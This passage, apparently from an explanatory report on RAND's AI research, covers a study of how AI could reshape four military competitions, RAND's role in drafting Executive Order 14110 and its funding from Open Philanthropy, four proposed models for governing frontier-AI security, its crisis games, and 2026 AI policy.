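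The center's researchers turned to combat in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), which analyzes how AI could affect four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. They asked what would happen if AI removed human brainpower as a bottleneck, according to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. They largely set aside PAF's question of whether AI can do a particular military job well.

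**Quantity against quality.** For decades the Pentagon has preferred small numbers of very good weapons. Burdette and colleagues think AI could favor larger numbers of cheaper ones. They use the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the time of World War I, in which a force's strength is

*S* = *q* × *N*²

Here *N* is the number of aircraft and *q* is how deadly each one is. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In the paper's example, 300 advanced jets, each nine times as deadly as an enemy drone, have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000. A force of 950 drones has a strength of 950² = 902,500, so the drones win, with about 300 left.

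The ninefold advantage comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet faced the American P-51D propeller fighter. The researchers suggest no side could expect a much larger lead over a capable enemy. They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. For the price of 300 J-20s, an air force could buy about 1,400 of the drones.

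The square law assumes that all the aircraft can fight at once, which would be hard for cheap drones flying long distances. If the 950 drones arrived in three equal waves, the jets would win under the same formula, with nearly 240 left. Range, bases and timing could therefore matter as much as price.

**Hiding against finding.** AI can combine images, radar and radio signals faster than people can, but it can also manage decoys, send fake radio traffic and move troops when satellites are not overhead. Burdette and colleagues, including Edward Geist, call systems that hide forces in these ways "fog of war machines". *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) had already argued that technologies of misdirection were winning, and the full article in War on the Rocks also used the phrase "fog of war machines".

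Part of the case for hiding is mathematical. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the detections. Adding ten decoys raises the number to about 6 × 10³⁶. Matching detections is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. But NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, and a commander may need only a good enough answer. The researchers also argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it does not have, which is probably the stronger argument.

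**Centralized versus decentralized command.** The researchers favor mission command, in which senior officers set goals and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect an AI general to direct every unit, or swarms of drones to make all their own decisions. However capable AI systems became, units at the front would still know things that headquarters did not, and headquarters would still have a wider view of the battle.

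**Cyber offense against cyber defense.** Attackers currently need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code. AI would help defenders more than attackers if it wrote software with far fewer flaws, although the AI systems protecting a network could themselves become targets. Nevo, however, expects AI to favor attackers in the near term. Both views can be right if criminals start using AI to find flaws before companies replace their old software.

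Burdette and colleagues advise the US military to use AI in ways that take advantage of mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. They warn that this will require organizational changes as well as new technology.

The AGI center relies on philanthropic gifts and RAND's income from operations, and its researchers start their own projects. They could therefore question the whole balance between cheap drones and advanced jets without first getting an Air Force steering group to approve the study. PAF works on a closely related subject, but its 2026 study of collaborative combat aircraft takes those uncrewed jets as given.

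### Defense researchers and newcomers

At least two of the report's seven authors, Geist and Dwight Phillips, had worked for PAF. Geist had also worked for NDRI. Phillips wrote a study on the use of commercial space services, according to RAND's *Dwight Phillips*, and RAND lists that study among its PAF publications. He also peer-reviewed the AGI scenarios that RAND published in 2025 with money from donors and its own operations.

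Other links are looser. Li Ang Zhang, who led PAF's study of A-10C parts, and Chad Heitzenrater, a co-author of the report on future war, each helped with the editing, review or strategy of the model-weights report. Keller Scholl and Domenique Lumpkin co-wrote *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how AI might change the power of nations. Scholl then led PAF's volume on mission planning, and Lumpkin joined Warren and colleagues on their 2025 study of Air Force intelligence. Few of these cases look like a permanent move from one agenda to the other.

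The biological study may also have had an institutional link to defense work. Its listing names the Acquisition and Technology Policy Program within Global and Emerging Risks, and NDRI conducted its 2019 study through a center with almost the same name. The similarity suggests, but does not prove, that RAND drew on an existing defense group.

RAND relied more on newcomers for its work on model security. It already had people who understood air combat when it began studying AI's effect on war, but it had less reason to employ specialists in how AI companies store their models. Nevo, now CAST's director, came from Google after leading a team there that used machine learning to forecast floods and tackle other humanitarian problems. Lahav worked on the model-weights report from outside RAND. CAST's leaders also include people with other roles at RAND, such as Henry Willis, who heads CAST's work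 on biological risk and is a professor at RAND's graduate school, according to RAND's *Staff*.

RAND says CAST's planned AI analysts would do some of this work "at machine speed and scale". They could search for past examples of 38 kinds of attack much faster than a person. They might be less able to replace the interviews and workshops behind the security levels, in which officials and company staff discussed weaknesses they would not describe in public. CAST would also have to decide which models to trust with that information, and the most capable ones belong to the companies whose security it studies.

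## RAND's part in AI policy from the 2023 executive order onward

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which would require developers of very large AI models to report to the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write it. RAND had received millions of dollars that year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds work on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Critics said that people who feared such a catastrophe were gaining power over AI policy through an institution that officials trusted on defense.

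### What RAND proposed to Congress

Matheny testified about AI at least three times in the first half of 2023, with more specific proposals each time. In March, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023) suggested that the government consider regulating AI and tracking where powerful AI hardware went. In April, *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) said the government could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. Matheny also called for a licensing regime at that hearing, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

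In June, Matheny gave the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) hearing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, an operation being a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. A model with one trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

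Jeff Alstott used the same number in September, when he led the Technology and Security Policy Center, one of CAST's two predecessors. The threshold was several times higher than the computing power used to build any AI system at the time, so it would have applied only to future models. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) made six recommendations, four about AI and two about companies that make synthetic genes.

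### What the order required

The order used the law Matheny had suggested and the threshold both witnesses had given, 10²⁶ operations. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models above that threshold (Federal Register, 2023). The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a distinction Alstott had not proposed.

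Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them. The order set the reporting threshold at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, a speed that would produce 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so the rule covered machines that could train a reportable model in perhaps a month.

On AI, however, Alstott had asked for considerably more than the order's reporting section required.

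| Alstott's recommendation | The order's reporting section |
|---|---|
| Owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced AI chips | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Cluster operators check the identity of anyone who may be training a powerful model | Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers must protect models above 10²⁶ operations from theft | Developers must report how they protect such models |
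| Independent assessors review models before release, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of safety tests |

The order would have given officials much more information about frontier AI, but this section gave them no power to stop a release.

### How much of it RAND wrote

Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarized Politico's findings in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, a senior information scientist at RAND (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4 of the order, which contains the reporting rules. Matheny acknowledged RAND's help a few days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson later described that help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

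Both descriptions could be accurate if RAND sent several pages of draft text that White House lawyers then rewrote. Without the drafts, it is hard to know how much of RAND's wording survived.

The order's reporting section left out binding security rules and independent review before release, so Cruz overstated the match when he wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order's use of both the Defense Production Act and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as Alstott had proposed, is better evidence of influence. Many people wanted safer AI in 2023, but far fewer would have independently chosen that combination.

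Still, the ideas could have come from either RAND or the White House. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in the White House, and their testimony may have drawn on plans already discussed with officials. RAND clearly contributed to the order, but the White House might have adopted similar rules without RAND.

### The gifts from Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy made at least five gifts to RAND for this kind of work, totaling about $29.5 million. The list below combines the amounts in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) with Cruz's total of $16 million for 2023, which was used to calculate the April figure by subtraction.

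| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | About $5.5 million | Fellowships and research on emerging technology |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a new China center and a research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| Date not listed | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |

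Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend at least four of these gifts. He used the October 2023 research fund to produce information for policymakers about emerging technology and security, work that Open Philanthropy openly funded.

Matheny probably did not adopt his views because of the gifts, since he had proposed tracking AI hardware in March 2023, before the first one. But Open Philanthropy had known him for years. It gave $97 million between 2019 and 2021 to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny founded, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Open Philanthropy cited his record at Georgetown, in intelligence research and in the White House when it explained the $2.5 million gift.

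A donor can gain influence by supporting someone who already agrees with it. Open Philanthropy's money could pay for more fellows and more studies on questions that it and Matheny both considered important, so it did not need to tell him what to recommend. RAND's standard assurance is that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations, but this does not address the concern that donors influence which subjects it studies.

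### Too alarmed, or too close to AI companies?

Some critics think RAND helped spread exaggerated fears about AI. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* treats RAND's work on the order as part of a wider effort by effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence to do the most good. In November 2025, David Sacks, who was then President Donald Trump's AI adviser, accused Open Philanthropy of spending "propaganda money" to frighten the public, according to Fortune (2025). He cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the two countries' politics and media differ so much that the gap is weak evidence of one grantmaker's effect.

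Cruz was more concerned that RAND was helping established AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder with Cari Tuna, was an early investor in Anthropic. When Biden signed the order, Matheny was a member of the trust that oversees the company. Cruz's letter described Matheny as still a member in September 2024, but he had left in December 2023. His earlier membership was still a conflict of interest, because RAND was advising the White House on rules that would apply to Anthropic.

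It is less clear that the rules would have protected Anthropic from competitors. At the June 2023 hearing, venture capitalist Shahin Farshchi testified that the most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train. A company that could afford to train a model above the threshold could probably afford to file a report. RAND's witnesses had also advocated both licensing and review before release, either of which could have been a much larger burden for a new competitor. Matheny told the committee that many AI firms wanted government oversight because it was "good for their business", which is close to what Cruz feared.

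Cruz also thought RAND was too close to the Biden administration, and cited two Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on misinformation. Critics could therefore attack RAND for its ties to donors, companies or government.

The House Science Committee was concerned about how agencies would carry out the order, and in December 2023 its members wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, about its new work on AI safety. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) interpreted the letter as a warning about research from groups such as RAND. The order had asked NIST to write guidelines for safety tests, and developers would report results based on them. Anyone who shaped the guidelines could therefore affect what companies tested, even if they had no part in drafting the order.

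### Four ways to govern frontier-AI security

According to the U.S. Code, Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, when it was less than 15 months old. In a 2024 paper that Cruz quoted, RAND researchers Todd Helmus and Bilva Chandra had warned that a new president could overturn the order and advised Congress to consider more permanent laws.

RAND's next major proposal was less tied to one kind of government. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven sets of security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed experts from government and AI companies. They concluded that such rules need a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. They then described four governance models for securing frontier AI.

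| Model | Who takes part | Enforcement | Expected security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All high-risk developers, under a new law | Inspections, penalties and suspension of operations | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers that want to sell to the government | Loss of authorization | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Loss of certification and public disclosure | Medium to low | Low |
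| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to cooperate | None | Low | None |

Under the first model, government testers could try to break into a company's systems themselves. The fourth relies on cooperation, such as sharing intelligence about threats or helping companies vet their staff.

Mitch and colleagues advised officials who think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe to consider government standards, and those who expect less serious harm to consider lighter rules. This advice is more cautious than RAND's 2023 testimony, which recommended specific requirements. But the report rated only government standards "high" for security, which makes them the fairly clear choice for anyone seriously worried about theft by a foreign state. The ratings are judgments based on other industries, since no comparable system for AI existed to measure.

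RAND began the work on its own initiative and funded it with gifts from Open Philanthropy and others and with income from operations. One of the two peer reviewers was Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought into the Biden White House to help develop AI policy. Buchanan, too, came from the Georgetown center that Open Philanthropy funded. The Washington Examiner later reported that some people saw such arrangements as a conflict of interest, but added that these ties do not mean donors dictated anyone's opinions. Buchanan denied breaking any ethics rules and said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. It is not improper for a former official to review a report, but a reviewer with fewer ties to Matheny might have been more likely to question its assumptions.

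### Games about a crisis

The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reaches officials more directly, through crisis games. In its "Day After AGI" games, part of the Infinite Potential platform, participants face an emergency that also signals a major advance in AI. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion while the players work out what the emergency means (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). The team had run 52 games drawn from nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven, a member of the team.

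One scenario begins when a virus that AI helped to create is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games based on this scenario. The 119 participants, about 12 per game, included senior government officials, analysts and subject experts.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, November 16, 2026) covers 26 games about an economic crisis and about the effects on business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs very quickly. The report concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. RAND paid for the report from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts.

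The games are better at exposing gaps in planning than at predicting the future. In a scenario where AI has taken over most office work, players will worry about unemployment, but running 26 games with that premise does not make the scenario more likely. A player who asks which agency could send money to ten million newly jobless people, and finds that nobody in the room knows, has still learned something useful even if the crisis never happens. The games also let RAND present its concerns to people who may later make decisions, though this influence would be very hard to trace in a law.

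### RAND and the policies of 2026

In June 2026, Trump signed an order with a voluntary version of an idea Alstott had proposed in 2023. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to the Federal Register. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that officials identify these models through classified tests of their hacking ability, whereas Biden's order relied on computing power.

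*Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that the order rules out mandatory licensing and that an earlier outline had allowed 90 days of access. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key role in lobbying Trump against signing in May. The final order most resembles the fourth of RAND's models, in which companies cooperate voluntarily. Because this model also requires the least of companies, industry lobbying is a simpler explanation for the order than RAND's report.

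The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, is closer to RAND's stricter proposals. It would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Mitch and colleagues had recommended audits, incident reports and rules in proportion to risk. But these are common features of safety regulation, and RAND had taken them from other industries, so the resemblance is much weaker evidence of RAND's influence than the shared threshold of 2023. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had also signed the 2023 letter to NIST, which suggests that someone can worry about who advises the government and still support regulating AI.

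### Where the defense centers appear

PAF contributed to this debate most clearly through *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 report in RAND's Air Force series. Matheny cited it in a footnote in both March and April 2023 as evidence that China and Russia were pursuing military AI. He used it to support the case for urgency, not the rules on reporting. Cruz criticized RAND's homeland-security research but not the work of PAF or NDRI.

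The defense centers may have mattered more through their reputation. Matheny's March and April statements and Alstott's in September all opened by citing RAND's 75 years of national security research and its four federal centers. Senators heard proposals about frontier AI from an organization they knew mainly for defense work, while donors were paying for much of its expansion into AI policy. This contrast is the strongest part of the critics' case, though RAND did have researchers who understood both defense and frontier AI.

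PAF's own advice reaches a decision-maker more directly, because each study has a senior sponsor who already wanted an answer. If the Air Force accepts PAF's method for stocking A-10C spare parts, it can change its software without action by Congress or the president. NDRI's advice can be harder to carry out, since some of it may need action by Congress. Publication alone does not show that a sponsor followed either center's recommendations.
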